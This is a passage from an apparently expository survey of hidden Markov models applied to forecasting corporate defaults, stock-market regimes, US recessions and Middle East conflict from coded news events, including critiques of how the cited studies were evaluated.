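Contagion and a shared hidden state are hard to separate because both make one default a warning of others. In the 1,000-firm example, learning that one firm has defaulted raises another firm's chance of default in the same year from 1% to 2%, because the year is now more likely to be high-risk. A contagion model could produce the same 2%. Which explanation is right may not matter for forecasting, but it matters a great deal to a government considering a rescue, because saving a company protects others only if its default would have harmed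 them.

Berentsen, Bulla and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling clusters of corporate defaults*, put both explanations in one model. They counted monthly bankruptcies of large American companies from January 1985 to September 2017, 1,065 in all. In their model, the expected number in a month is

λ<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*λ<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *bX*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + exp(α + β*y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *X*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the previous month's bankruptcies and *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is an economic variable. All four coefficients depend on a hidden state, or regime. The term with *b* represents contagion, which a basic HMM rules out.

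With a single regime and stock-market volatility as the economic variable, contagion accounted for 75–85% of expected bankruptcies during the waves. With two regimes, economic conditions accounted for 70–75% in the 2007–08 crisis, but contagion remained the larger source in the two earlier waves. The estimate of *b* was zero in the calm regime and 0.073 (standard error 0.083) in the other, so the data are compatible with no direct contagion. A positive *b* would not prove contagion either, since past bankruptcies also help predict future ones if both have a lasting cause that the model omits.

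Other studies disagree. Berentsen and colleagues cite work by Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler that found strong contagion even after allowing for frailty, and a paper by Lando and Nielsen that found none. Ching, Siu and colleagues, in *Modeling default data via an interactive hidden Markov model*, combine the mechanisms differently, by letting the number of defaults change the probabilities of moving between risk states. A wave of defaults can then push a whole sector into the high-risk state. *Estimation and Inference for Latent Markov Models by Fourier Recursions* (2026) represents all the causes by one continuous hidden factor, called "bankruptcy pressure", instead of trying to separate them.

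Berentsen and colleagues also ran the most convincing forecasting test of hidden states for defaults. From 1995 onwards, they refitted each model every month and forecast the next month's bankruptcies, 272 forecasts in all. These are the average log scores, where lower is better:

| Information used | One regime | Two hidden regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcies | 1.966 | 1.917 |
| Past bankruptcies and stock-market volatility | 1.914 | 1.883 |

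The single-regime model is hard to beat because it already uses the recent level of bankruptcies. Adding hidden regimes improved the score with each of the eight economic variables tried, and also with no economic variable. A third regime made the forecasts worse. Hidden regimes alone improved the score about as much as adding stock-market volatility to the single-regime model, so part of what the regimes capture is visible in the stock market. Using both improved the score by 0.031 over volatility alone, a small monthly gain equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 3% more probability on average. The researchers chose volatility partly because it forecast well in this test, so the scores in the bottom row may slightly overstate the models' accuracy.

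### Forecasting which company will fail

The basic default HMM gives every company in the portfolio the same chance of default, so it can't rank them. Even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would barely improve the forecast for an individual company. In the 1,000-firm example, knowing whether the year is high-risk removes 91% of the variance in the number of defaults, but improves the Brier score for a single firm by only 1%.

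Ranking companies by default risk requires information about each one. Duffie and colleagues report that, in an earlier model without frailty, their measured variables, including distance to default and stock returns, predicted individual defaults out of sample substantially better than credit ratings did. The shared factor *Y<sub>t</sub>* multiplies every company's default rate by the same amount, so adding it leaves the ranking unchanged. It improves the forecast of the total number of defaults, while *U<sub>it</sub>* and *Z<sub>i</sub>* separate the safer companies from the riskier ones.

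*Recovering Posterior Beliefs in Credit Risk* (2026) uses a different kind of hidden state to forecast defaults by individual borrowers. Each borrower belongs to one of several hidden risk profiles, and the lender infers the probability of each profile from the borrower's scores. For example, if a borrower has a 70% chance of belonging to a profile with a 1% default rate and a 30% chance of belonging to one with a 10% rate, the forecast is 3.7%. An HMM forecast uses the same weighted average, but this method has no Markov chain because it models differences between borrowers, not changes over time. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated borrowers, whose true default probabilities are known, so it does not yet show that the method improves forecasts for real loans.

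## Stock-market direction and US recessions

Economists usually know the HMM as the regime-switching model. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, used it to describe growth in US national output, with a hidden state that sets the average growth rate. Unlike in a basic HMM, each observation also depends on earlier observations. With one lag, the model is

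*y<sub>t</sub>* − μ(*C<sub>t</sub>*) = φ [ *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − μ(*C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) ] + ε<sub>*t*</sub>

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is growth in quarter *t*, μ(*C<sub>t</sub>*) is average growth in that quarter's state, and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is random. The number φ determines how much of one quarter's departure from the average carries over to the next. If φ is 0, this is a basic HMM. Otherwise the formula involves both the present state and the previous one, so the filter has to keep a probability for each pair of states.

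In postwar data, Hamilton found that the US economy repeatedly switched between two hidden states, one with positive average growth and one with negative, and that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%. He suggested using these states as an objective definition of a recession. Other researchers have fitted similar models to share prices, calling the states bull and bear markets. The hidden states are quite good for recognising a recession but nearly useless for predicting whether the market will rise the next day.

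### Direction and volatility

*Statistics for Hidden Markov Models* (2024) gives several ways to define bull and bear markets directly from prices, without hidden states. Under one definition, a bear market begins after three falling months in a row and ends after three rising months. In a five-year example, the market lost an average of 3.3% in bear months and gained 1.0% in bull months. But each month's label depends partly on that month's return, so this difference is a poor guide to the next month's return.

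An HMM infers the states instead. Suppose the market is calm on 75% of days and turbulent on the rest, and that it rises on 55% of calm days and 48% of turbulent days. A forecaster who always predicts "up" is right on 53.25% of days. A forecaster who always knows the state would predict "down" on turbulent days and be right on 54.25% of days. The two disagree only on turbulent days, when the second is right 52% of the time. The expected difference between them would take about 2,500 turbulent days, or 40 years of trading, to reach two standard errors.

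Long-lasting states don't help much here. They make the present state easier to infer and project forward, but they can't raise the 54.25% ceiling. A forecaster who saw only whether the market rose or fell each day would hardly ever predict a fall. Even if the state never changed, it would take 14 falling days in a row to bring the chance of a rise below 50%.

Regimes differ far more in volatility, the typical size of price moves. If returns in state *i* follow a normal distribution with mean μ<sub>*i*</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>*i*</sub>, the chance of a rise is Φ(μ<sub>*i*</sub>/σ<sub>*i*</sub>), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Daily means are tiny compared with daily standard deviations, so this chance is always close to one half. For example, means of +0.09% and −0.09% with standard deviations of 0.7% and 1.8% give the 55% and 48% above.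 The same numbers make large moves much easier to forecast:

| Event | Calm | Turbulent | Most that knowing the state can improve the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rises | 55% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Market moves more than 2% either way | 0.5% | 27% | 20% |

The filter's estimate of the state also depends mainly on the size of returns. A 3% rise is about 500 times as likely on a turbulent day as on a calm one, so a large gain can slightly lower the model's forecast for the next day.

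Gorynin, Monfrini and Pieczynski, in *Pairwise Markov Models for Stock Index Forecasting*, extended the HMM so that today's return can directly affect tomorrow's return and state. They forecast the direction of one mining company's shares over 200 days in 1993–94. Before costs, a trading rule based on the HMM earned 10–17%, depending on a tuning parameter, and one based on the extended model earned 14–21%. The standard error of a success rate over 200 days is 3.5 percentage points, several times the gain from knowing the state perfectly in the example above.

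### Trading on the states

The natural baseline for forecasting direction is to predict "up" every time. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) tested forecasts based on the market's historical average return from May 1981 to December 2021. The average was always positive, so an investor who followed it would have bought and held shares. A regime model is useful only if trading on it returns more than buying and holding after trading costs, or at least gives a similar return with less risk.

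In one of the more careful tests, *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization Across Hidden Market Regimes*, Nystrup, Madsen and Lindström (2017) fitted a two-state HMM to daily returns on the MSCI World index of global shares from 1997 to 2015. They updated the model's parameters every day, giving more weight to recent returns. The model forecast the mean and variance of returns over the next 100 days, and an optimizer used these forecasts to plan a sequence of trades between shares and cash. The investor made only the first trade, then planned again the next day.

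With trading costs, a probability just above one half isn't enough to act on. With the parameters of 2 January 2012 and no costs, an investor who cared only about returns would hold shares whenever the probability of the calm state exceeded 0.55. With a cost of 2% per trade, the same investor would buy above 0.75, sell below 0.17 and do nothing in between.

In the main test, Nystrup and colleagues charged 0.1% per trade, delayed each trade by a day and paid no interest on cash. One version of the strategy also added an imaginary 2% cost when planning trades, to discourage frequent trading:

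| Strategy | Yearly return | Standard deviation | Largest fall from a peak | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | 6.5% | 12% | 26% | 4.16 |
| HMM, discouraged from trading | 6.9% | 11% | 25% | 1.17 |
| Fixed trading rule based on the states | 4.6% | 12% | 34% | 1.94 |
| Buy and hold | 5.6% | 18% | 57% | 0 |
| Constant 69% shares, 31% cash | 4.1% | 13% | 44% | 0.09 |

The constant mix is the most informative comparison for the first HMM strategy, because both hold the same amount of shares on average. The HMM strategy had a similar standard deviation but its largest fall was much smaller, so its timing helped it avoid losses in this period. The evidence that it raises returns is much weaker. It beat buy and hold by about one percentage point, but by a rough calculation that lead has a standard error of three points, because 18 years is a short record.

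The HMM strategy is also sensitive to delay, earning 6.5% a year with a one-day wait and 7.6% without it. The version that traded less lost only 0.1 percentage points from the delay. The period contained two long market falls, in the early 2000s and in 2008, and avoiding most of them would be enough to produce the smaller losses in the table. Nystrup and colleagues also obtained higher returns and lower risk than buy and hold for several other indices, but major stock markets tend to fall together, so these results are not independent.

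Other work also finds more value in controlling risk than in predicting direction. In *How do Regimes Affect Asset Allocation?*, Ang and Bekaert (2003) report that regimes are hard to exploit when choosing among the world's stock markets, although a switching strategy still beat static ones out of sample. The gain was larger when investors could also move into bonds and cash. Nystrup and Boyd tested a multi-asset strategy over two decades and found that it reduced large losses with little or no loss of risk-adjusted return.

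### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Volatility regimes remain distinct in new data. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) combines hidden states with a standard model in which large price moves raise expected volatility. In hourly data from 2021 to 2025 that were not used for fitting, annual volatility was 3.7% in the calm state, 10.9% in the turbulent state and 24.7% in the crisis state. The states lasted less than six hours on average, much shorter than bull and bear markets.

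States can also switch inconveniently often when an analyst refits the model every month. In *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026), the trading signal from one HMM changed 118 times in 435 months. In *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026), an HMM for Indonesian assets switched 26 times in 56 months. Some of these switches may reflect real changes in the market, but refitting can also move the boundary between states or swap their labels. Investors pay for each resulting trade, whatever caused the switch.

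Trading costs can cancel out the gains from a forecasting model, and a backtest that leaves them out won't show this. *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a better balance of risk and return than holding American shares, but sets trading costs to zero. In *Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence* (2025), three return-forecasting models required a lot of trading, and after costs none was significantly better for investors than using the historical average. Buying and holding was significantly better than the historical average, by the equivalent of 1.51% a year, although it did badly when the market was falling.

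### From GDP to a recession signal

Recessions suit a hidden Markov model better than stock-market direction does, because growth differs clearly between recessions and expansions, and forecasters can check the model's states against published dates. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, eventually publishes the dates when each recession began and ended.

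Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, describes a model that Chauvet and Hamilton developed using only the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). It drops the lagged observation of the 1989 model, leaving a two-state HMM with normally distributed growth. They fitted it to data from 1947 to 2004 without using the official dates. The estimates were still close to the values calculated from those dates:

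| | From official dates | From GDP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in an expansion | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average growth in a recession | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| Standard deviation of growth | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Chance that an expansion continues | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chance that a recession continues | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A single quarter's GDP growth is often ambiguous. Hamilton's *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* shows that GDP grew in 19 of 45 recession quarters and shrank in 10 expansion quarters. If GDP grows at an annual rate of 1% in a quarter and the forecaster knows nothing else, the chance that the quarter is in a recession is 21%, about the same as the long-run share of recession quarters. If the previous quarter's rate was 6%, the chance is only 10% before the 1% figure arrives and 11% afterwards.

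Chauvet and Hamilton turn these probabilities into announcements by waiting one extra quarter and using the new data to re-estimate the previous quarter's probability. They declare a recession when that probability exceeds about two-thirds and declare it over when it falls below about one-third. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes around one half from starting and ending recessions every few months. Once they declare a recession, they date its start to the first quarter in the latest run of quarters with probabilities above one half.

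### Revised data and late dates

The extra quarter is necessary partly because statistical agencies revise GDP. Figures published in late 2002 showed output falling for three consecutive quarters in 2001, but the recession was much less obvious in the figures available in January 2002, when it was already over. Testing a model on today's revised data gives it information that no forecaster had at the time, even if the filter never uses a later quarter.

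In *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (2006), Chauvet and Hamilton tested their recession signals using only the data available at each date, and re-estimated the parameters each time. The signals were considerably less reliable than with revised data. Waiting for another quarter of GDP data, or another month of the monthly indicators, reduced the risk of a wrong call.

The NBER committee deals with the same problem by waiting. Chauvet explains that the committee announces a date only when there is no doubt, which requires a lot of revised data. In April 1991, it announced a recession that had begun in August 1990 and ended in March 1991. It did not announce until July 2003 that the 2001 recession had ended in November 2001. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, calculate that between 1979 and 2021 the committee announced recessions an average of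 6.3 months after they began.

The GDP rule isn't consistently faster:

| Official peak | NBER announcement | GDP rule's announcement | Start according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | June 1980 | November 1979 | Spring 1979 |
| Summer 1981 | January 1982 | February 1982 | Spring 1981 |
| Summer 1990 | April 1991 | February 1991 | Late 1989 |
| Early 2001 | November 2001 | February 2002 | Early 2001 |
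| Late 2007 | December 2008 | January 2009 | Late 2007 |

Each of the rule's calls matches an official recession, so none is a plain false alarm. But the November 1979 call came while the economy was still expanding, by the committee's dates, and it looks like an early success only because a recession soon followed. The rule did better with the end of the 2001 recession, which it would have signaled almost a year before the committee announced it.

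Only the last row of the table comes from announcements made in real time. For the other rows, researchers ran a simulation with the data available at the time, but they already knew which recessions had happened. Hamilton has published the index every quarter since July 2005, and by January 2021 it had produced four announcements, which marked the start and end of the 2007–09 and 2020 recessions. None was a false alarm, but two recessions are a small sample.

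The delay in calling the recession until 2009 was due more to the data than to the model. In October 2008, the probability of a recession was 46.9%, because the published figures still showed growth in the first half of that year. It rose to 88.4% in January 2009, when the first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed output falling at an annual rate of about 4%.

The extreme fall in output during the recession of spring 2020 severely distorted the maximum likelihood estimates. A third state would have contained only one quarter, so Hamilton has kept the parameters fixed since then.

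### Monthly data

Monthly series should give an earlier signal. Chauvet's model combines employment, industrial production, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. A continuous factor represents the condition of the economy, and its average depends on whether the hidden state is expansion or recession. Each series follows this factor but also moves independently. Chauvet points out that the sales figures arrive with a two-month delay, so the probabilities of each state do too.

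Chauvet and Piger tested a version of this model in 2008 and proposed announcing a recession once its probability had stayed above 80% for three consecutive months. In their test on data available at the time, the model raised no false alarms and identified the ends of recessions considerably faster than the committee did. Piger later published the probabilities live. Hamilton reports that the first reading for September 2008 was 99.2%, but the first reading for October was 16.1%, because industrial production and incomes had temporarily risen. The rule signalled a recession on 1 January 2009, a month after the NBER announced it, and dated its start to February 2008.

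Other models were quicker. Chauvet, using a different employment measure from the one in the regular index, announced in April 2008 that a recession had begun the previous December. The same month, Hamilton published results from a model of employment in 48 US states that put the probability of a national recession close to 100%. Hamilton did not trust this figure, because the model assumed that only shared recessions made employment in different states move together, and so treated the 48 series as far more independent than they were. Finding a model that happened to detect a past recession early is also much easier than knowing which model will detect the next one early.

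Simple threshold rules may detect recessions as quickly as hidden Markov models. Sikand and Zhang compare first-release GDP with its recent peak and signal a recession when the drop exceeds a threshold. They found 137,457 rules that identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 with no false alarms. The two they selected signaled a recession an average of three months after it began. With so many candidates and only 12 recessions, some would fit well by luck. Their rules also gave no false alarms from 2022 to 2025, but no recession occurred in those years to test whether they would detect one.

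### Forecasting the next recession

All of these methods try to recognise a recession that has already begun, and a basic HMM can't do much more. If a forecaster knows that the economy is expanding, the official dates imply a 5% chance of a recession in the next quarter and a 13% chance in the quarter a year from now. The forecast for any single quarter never exceeds the long-run share of recession quarters, about 19%. The chance that a recession begins within the coming year is also about 19%, however long the expansion has lasted.

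To do better, a forecaster needs a variable that changes before the economy does. James Stock and Mark Watson built a model with a continuous hidden factor and several such leading indicators, and published its forecasts every month from 1988. Its forecasts had looked excellent on past data, but as Hamilton recounts, its probabilities of a recession three and six months ahead stayed below 50% throughout the 1990–91 recession. One of its indicators, the gap between companies' short-term borrowing costs and the government's, had risen sharply before earlier recessions but hardly moved in 1990. The part of the model that estimated current conditions did much better, and indicated a recession by November 1990.

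Hamilton suggests that recessions may be hard to predict for the same reason that share prices are. If companies could see a recession coming, they would cut inventories and postpone hiring, and the central bank would lower interest rates earlier. The recession might then not happen.

The best-known leading indicator is the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. Short-term rates have usually risen above long-term ones before American recessions. Jonathan Wright's 2006 model gives the chance of a recession at some point in the next four quarters as

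Φ(−2.17 − 0.76 × (ten-year yield − three-month yield) + 0.35 × federal funds rate)

The federal funds rate is the overnight interest rate that the US central bank steers. If it is 5% and the three-month and ten-year yields are equal, the formula gives 34%. If the three-month yield is instead half a percentage point higher than the ten-year yield, the formula gives 48%.

A website published this forecast weekly from April 2006 to August 2008. The forecast peaked at 50% in April 2007, eight months before the recession began, which was a useful warning compared with the HMM's constant 19%. But it then fell steadily to 10% in August 2008, when the recession was well under way and about to get much worse. Hamilton counts the model as a failure, which seems fair given its 2008 forecasts but a little harsh on the one from April 2007.

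The formula would also have given a clear false alarm more recently. In mid-2023, the three-month yield was about 1.5 points above the ten-year yield and the federal funds rate was about 5%, which gives a probability of 76%. No official recession had begun by the end of 2025.

Hidden states and leading indicators can go into the same model. Tian and Shen (2019), in *Predictive power of Markovian models*, compared HMMs and observed Markov models with probit models, the family that includes Wright's formula. They forecast US recessions one to twelve months ahead from interest-rate gaps, share prices, the money supply and national income. In one test, they fitted the models to data from July 1964 to December 1989 and evaluated them on the remaining years to 2017. In another, they refitted the models on a moving ten-year window.

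Tian and Shen conclude that the Markov models were better at detecting recessions and capturing how long they lasted. Interest-rate gaps and output were the most useful predictors, so the comparison supports adding states to a yield-curve model more than it supports replacing the yield curve. Refitting the models on a moving ten-year window had mixed effects, since the window may contain only one recession and a few unusual shocks can change the estimates. Tian and Shen acknowledge that forecasting one month ahead is close to detecting a recession that has already begun, so success at one month is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than success a year ahead.

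The result is harder to interpret because they scored forecasts by the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score. If the true chance of a recession is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected error of 0.32, while a forecast of zero has one of 0.20. The score therefore favours forecasts close to 0 or 1, whether or not that confidence is justified. The test years also contain only three recessions, too few to tell a lasting advantage from a good fit to those episodes.

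## Middle East conflicts in coded news reports

Researchers who apply HMMs to international conflict often rely on news reports, which a computer program turns into a sequence of categories. Unlike economists, who can check a model's recessions against official dates, these researchers have no official dates for when two enemies move from tension to crisis.

### From news reports to categories

Event data record who did what to whom, and when. In *Analyzing International Event Data*, Schrodt and Gerner (2000) define an event as an interaction at a specific time that can be described in a sentence with one actor as the subject, another as the object and a transitive verb. "Syria accused Israel" is one event. A sentence about French and Russian officials visiting Baghdad and Tehran yields eight events, because each of the four pairs of visitor and host counts as both a visit and a hosting.

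Their Kansas Event Data System took the opening sentences of Reuters stories, matched the verbs against a dictionary and gave each event one of 22 codes. Later work often uses five groups:

| Group | Typical events |
|---|---|
| No event | No report that day |
| Verbal cooperation | Meetings, promises, agreements |
| Material cooperation | Concessions, aid |
| Verbal conflict | Accusations, threats |
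| Material conflict | Arrests, armed attacks |

Each pair of actors has two sequences, one for each direction, so Israel's actions towards Lebanon are recorded separately from Lebanon's towards Israel. The program sometimes makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, if a report says an ambassador "blasted" a policy at the United Nations, the program can record a military attack.

### Choosing between two models

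A speech recogniser can identify a spoken digit by keeping one HMM for each digit and choosing the one that gives the recording the highest probability. Schrodt (1997), in *Pattern Recognition of International Crises using Hidden Markov Models*, applied the same method to crises, fitting one HMM to five historical crises that involved war and another to five that didn't. Each model had six states, meant to represent the phases of a crisis, and the process could only stay in a phase or move to the next.

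By Bayes' rule, a new sequence changes the odds of war as follows:

odds of war, given the sequence = odds beforehand × *L*<sub>war</sub> / *L*<sub>nonwar</sub>

Here *L* is the likelihood of the sequence under each model, computed by the forward recursion. Schrodt chose the model with the higher likelihood, which amounts to assuming beforehand that war and nonwar are equally likely. India's actions towards Pakistan in the 1971 crisis are more than 10<sup>50</sup> times as probable under the war model, while Britain's actions towards Portugal in 1889–90 are only 8% more probable under the nonwar model. The India–Pakistan ratio does not give a believable probability of war, because an HMM treats events within a state as independent and so counts a burst of related reports as many separate pieces of evidence.

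Schrodt then classified ten other crises, with one sequence for each direction between the main opponents. The models correctly classified 15 of 17 sequences from wars and 10 of 16 from crises without war. Their overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 52% for answering "war" every time. However, sequences from the same crisis are not independent, and three of the six errors for crises without war came from the Berlin blockade.

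This tests classification out of sample, but not forecasting, because the sequences run from the beginning of each crisis to its end and can include the fighting itself. In the war model's final state, 58% of the entries are uses of force, while in the nonwar model no state has more than 0.5%. The mistakes fit this pattern. The two misclassified war sequences, between Turkey and the Balkan League, contain a single use of force, and Germany's actions towards Czechoslovakia in 1938 look like war because they end with several. Schrodt acknowledges that looking for codes of military conflict would separate the two groups more simply.

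Schrodt also applied the models to the Middle East, using the last 100 entries at the end of each month. The difference between the two log-likelihoods correlated with a standard score of conflict and cooperation at 0.30 for Israel's actions towards the Palestinians, and at 0.15 and 0.20 for the two other pairs of actors. The standard score comes from the same news reports and roughly the same weeks, so these correlations indicate how well the models measure the present level of conflict.

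### Early warning in Lebanon and the Balkans

In *Early Warning of Conflict in Southern Lebanon using Hidden Markov Models*, Schrodt (1997) moved closer to forecasting. The new model allowed a crisis to return to an earlier phase. Schrodt fitted it to six cases of tit-for-tat violence between Israel and Arab forces, then ran it on the record for 1979–1997, excluding 1982–1985. It identified about half of the tit-for-tat conflicts, with one false positive.

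That half includes all six conflicts Schrodt used to fit the model, so the success rate on new conflicts must be lower. If there were 20 conflicts, for example, the model would have found four of the 14 new ones. The likelihood also depended so heavily on the number of days without reports that Schrodt judged it ineffective as an early warning.

The decoded states looked better. In some of the fitted models they gave three to six months' warning, and the result held in a split-sample test. But Schrodt ran 512 experiments, and a search that large will turn up some strong correlations by chance. The split protects against this only if Schrodt chose the models without using the second half of the data. Schrodt calls the approach promising but says it needs further validation.

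A study of the former Yugoslavia from 1991 to 1999 used the two-model method for real forecasts. As Parus Analytics' *Forecasting Papers*, a collection of abstracts, explains, Schrodt fitted one HMM to sequences of 100 events from one, three or six months before weeks of high conflict, and another to sequences from before weeks of low conflict. In Schrodt and Gerner's results for the five-group coding, one version penalizes false alarms more heavily and the other penalizes misses. These are the results one month ahead:

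| | Avoid false alarms | Avoid misses |
|---|---|---|
| All weeks forecast correctly | 74.4% | 61.9% |
| High-conflict weeks forecast correctly | 46.2% | 90.7% |
| Low-conflict weeks forecast correctly | 81.5% | 54.6% |
| High-conflict forecasts that were right | 38.9% | 33.7% |

These percentages imply that about 20% of weeks had high conflict, so forecasting "low" every week would have been right about 80% of the time, more often than either version. But the forecasts still contain information. In the version that avoids misses, high conflict followed 34% of the "high" forecasts and 4% of the "low" ones. Using those percentages as the forecast probabilities would give a Brier score about 13% better than forecasting the base rate every week.

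That figure is optimistic because the researchers drew the example sequences from the whole period and selected models that performed well on it. They also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple prediction that the current level of conflict would continue. Schrodt and Gerner retell the story of an analyst who, from 1910 to 1970, predicted that Europe would stay at peace whenever it was at peace and stay at war whenever it was at war, and was wrong only four times. Overall accuracy fell by only three to five percentage points when the lead time grew from one month to six. This suggests that the models mainly recognised long periods of war rather than events that specifically precede an outbreak.

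### Protests in Southeast Asia

In *Predicting Social Unrest Events with Hidden Markov Models Using GDELT*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2017) applied the same design to GDELT, a much larger database of machine-coded events from news around the world in over 100 languages. They fitted one HMM to the ten-day periods before major protests and another to periods that didn't lead to one. The daily observations were the shares of five kinds of event, such as demands and threats, plus the average tone of the reports and their average conflict score.

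They fitted the models to data from 2001 to 2013 and forecast protests from January 2014 to February 2016. The results were usually best one day ahead. They scored the forecasts by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of protest weeks forecast correctly and the share of other weeks forecast correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Country | Protest weeks in the test | HMMs | Logistic regression |
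|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 12 | 0.861 | 0.678 |
| Indonesia | 7 | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Philippines | 9 | 0.697 | 0.653 |
| Malaysia | 8 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| Cambodia | 7 | 0.694 | 0.649 |

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, used only totals over the period and ignored order. The HMMs did better in all five countries, but there were very few protests to predict. In Cambodia, correctly predicting one more protest week would raise balanced accuracy by 0.07, which is more than the HMMs' lead. Thailand is the only country where the lead is equivalent to correctly predicting several more protest weeks. A balanced accuracy of 0.69 also allows many false alarms. In Cambodia, it could mean correctly predicting five of the seven protest weeks while wrongly predicting protests in about 34 of the other 105 weeks.

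A more basic problem is that GDELT supplied the outcomes as well as the inputs. Qiao and colleagues counted a week as a protest week if GDELT contained unusually many mentions of protest, so they were forecasting news coverage from earlier news coverage. They say that, on inspection, their list of protests matches real events well, but their chart of the ten largest peaks for Thailand includes a demonstration by supporters of Connacht, an Irish rugby team.

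### One model for one conflict

The other method fits a single HMM to the conflict itself and calculates forecasts from the model's transition matrix, so it doesn't need a library of past crises. Shearer used it in *Forecasting Israeli-Palestinian Conflict with Hidden Markov Models*. The five hidden states are stable peace, unstable peace, threatened peace, crisis and conflict. The five possible observations are the groups in the first table.

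Shearer started with 27,679 events from 1979 to 2003 and reduced them to 8,872 daily codes. When a day had several events, Shearer averaged their group numbers and rounded up. Verbal cooperation is 2, verbal conflict is 3 and material conflict is 4, so a day with one meeting and one shooting becomes a day of verbal conflict. This loses important information because, as Schrodt and Gerner point out, talking and fighting tend to happen at the same time in this conflict.

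Shearer fitted a separate model to each of three periods, using the first half of each period to estimate the parameters and the second half to test the model. An expert on the conflict supplied starting values, which the Baum–Welch algorithm then refined. Each model has 40 transition and event probabilities, and those in the last model were estimated from only 357 days of data.

To forecast the time until conflict, let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the average number of days to reach it from state *i*. One day passes, and then the process is either in conflict or in some other state with its own average wait:

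*h<sub>i</sub>* = 1 + Σ<sub>*j* ≠ conflict</sub> γ<sub>*ij*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>*

Solving these equations gives the forecast for every state. Suppose that a crisis turns into conflict with probability 0.1 each day and eases into threatened peace with probability 0.1, and that threatened peace returns to crisis with probability 0.05. The average time from crisis to conflict is then 30 days. It would be 10 days if crises never eased, but many crises spend a long time in threatened peace before conflict begins.

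Shearer compared the forecasts with the state sequence that the Viterbi algorithm decoded from the test data:

| | 1979–1987 | 1988–1998 | 2001–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis to conflict, forecast | 112 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Crisis to conflict, decoded | 66 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Threatened peace to conflict, forecast | 155 days | 37 days | 13 days |
| Threatened peace to conflict, decoded | 140 days | 20 days | never in this state |
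| Chance that a crisis reaches conflict before stable peace, forecast | 35% | 91% | 85% |

The forecasts reflect the difference between the relatively calm first period and the two uprisings, or intifadas, that followed. But the data for the 1988–1998 model begin a month after the First Intifada started, and the data for the 2001–2003 model begin about a year after the Second Intifada started. The method was therefore never tested on forecasting the outbreak of either uprising. A forecaster in late 1987 would have had only the first model, with its average of 112 days from crisis to conflict.

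### States that validate themselves

The main weakness is that Shearer had to compare the forecasts with states decoded by the same model, because the true states are hidden. Shearer acknowledges that this biases the comparison in the model's favour and says there was no way to remove the bias.

The Viterbi algorithm uses the transition matrix to choose its sequence of states. If the matrix makes a move from crisis to conflict unlikely, stronger evidence is required for the sequence to include one, so the decoded waits tend to get longer along with the forecast ones. The algorithm also returns states for data that have none. With the parameters of the earlier quiet/active example, three events within five steps are enough for it to decode an active spell. In independent tosses with a 14% chance of an event, it would find roughly ten active spells in every 1,000 steps, and an analyst could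 calculate the average time between them even though they arose by chance.

Even on these favourable terms, the forecasts were poor. The forecast time from crisis to conflict was about twice the decoded time in all three periods. For 2001–2003, the model implied that the two sides would spend half their days in the three peaceful states, but the decoded sequence never entered them.

Shearer nevertheless considers the forecasts valid because every decoded average was within one standard deviation of the forecast. This test is easy to pass because the standard deviation of the geometric distribution that Shearer assumes is almost as large as its mean. A forecast of 112 days would pass if the decoded average were anywhere from about one day to 223. An average over many waits should also be much closer to the forecast than a single wait.

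Shearer makes one check from outside the model by charting the decoded states next to well-known events. The states rise during the First Intifada, fall around the Camp David talks of July 2000 and rise again afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that the states follow the violence in past data, but it doesn't test the model's forecasts.

*Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) takes a semi-supervised approach, in which researchers supply some of the state labels. These labels make the model's states less arbitrary, but they still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a crisis.

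### Forecasting the reports themselves

A forecaster can avoid the circularity by predicting something observable, which Shearer's model can already do. On each day of the test period, the analyst would run the filter, forecast the chance of a material-conflict code on the next day or any later day, and score that forecast against the codes that followed.

The reference forecasts should include the share of days with material conflict over the past month and an observed Markov model on the five codes. The HMM's hidden states are useful in forecasting only if it beats both. The two longer test periods, with 1,572 and 1,998 days, are long enough for a worthwhile test. The analyst would also have to change the daily coding so that a shooting is recorded even on a day with a meeting, for example by keeping the most violent event of the day.

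In *Forecasting violent events in the Middle East and North Africa*, Hossain, Gao and colleagues (2020) forecast an armed actor's military actions at several lead times. The hidden states in their model represent the actor's different ways of operating, and the observations are how often it carries out military actions. Because these actions are observable, the forecasts can be checked regardless of what the hidden states mean.

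### When the coverage changes

Scoring forecasts against news reports still leaves the problem that the reports are an incomplete record. Schrodt and Gerner estimate that event data capture no more than a few percent of political activity, apart from extreme events such as the outbreak of war. They write the observed frequencies of the codes as

*x* = *MD*(*r* + *n*)

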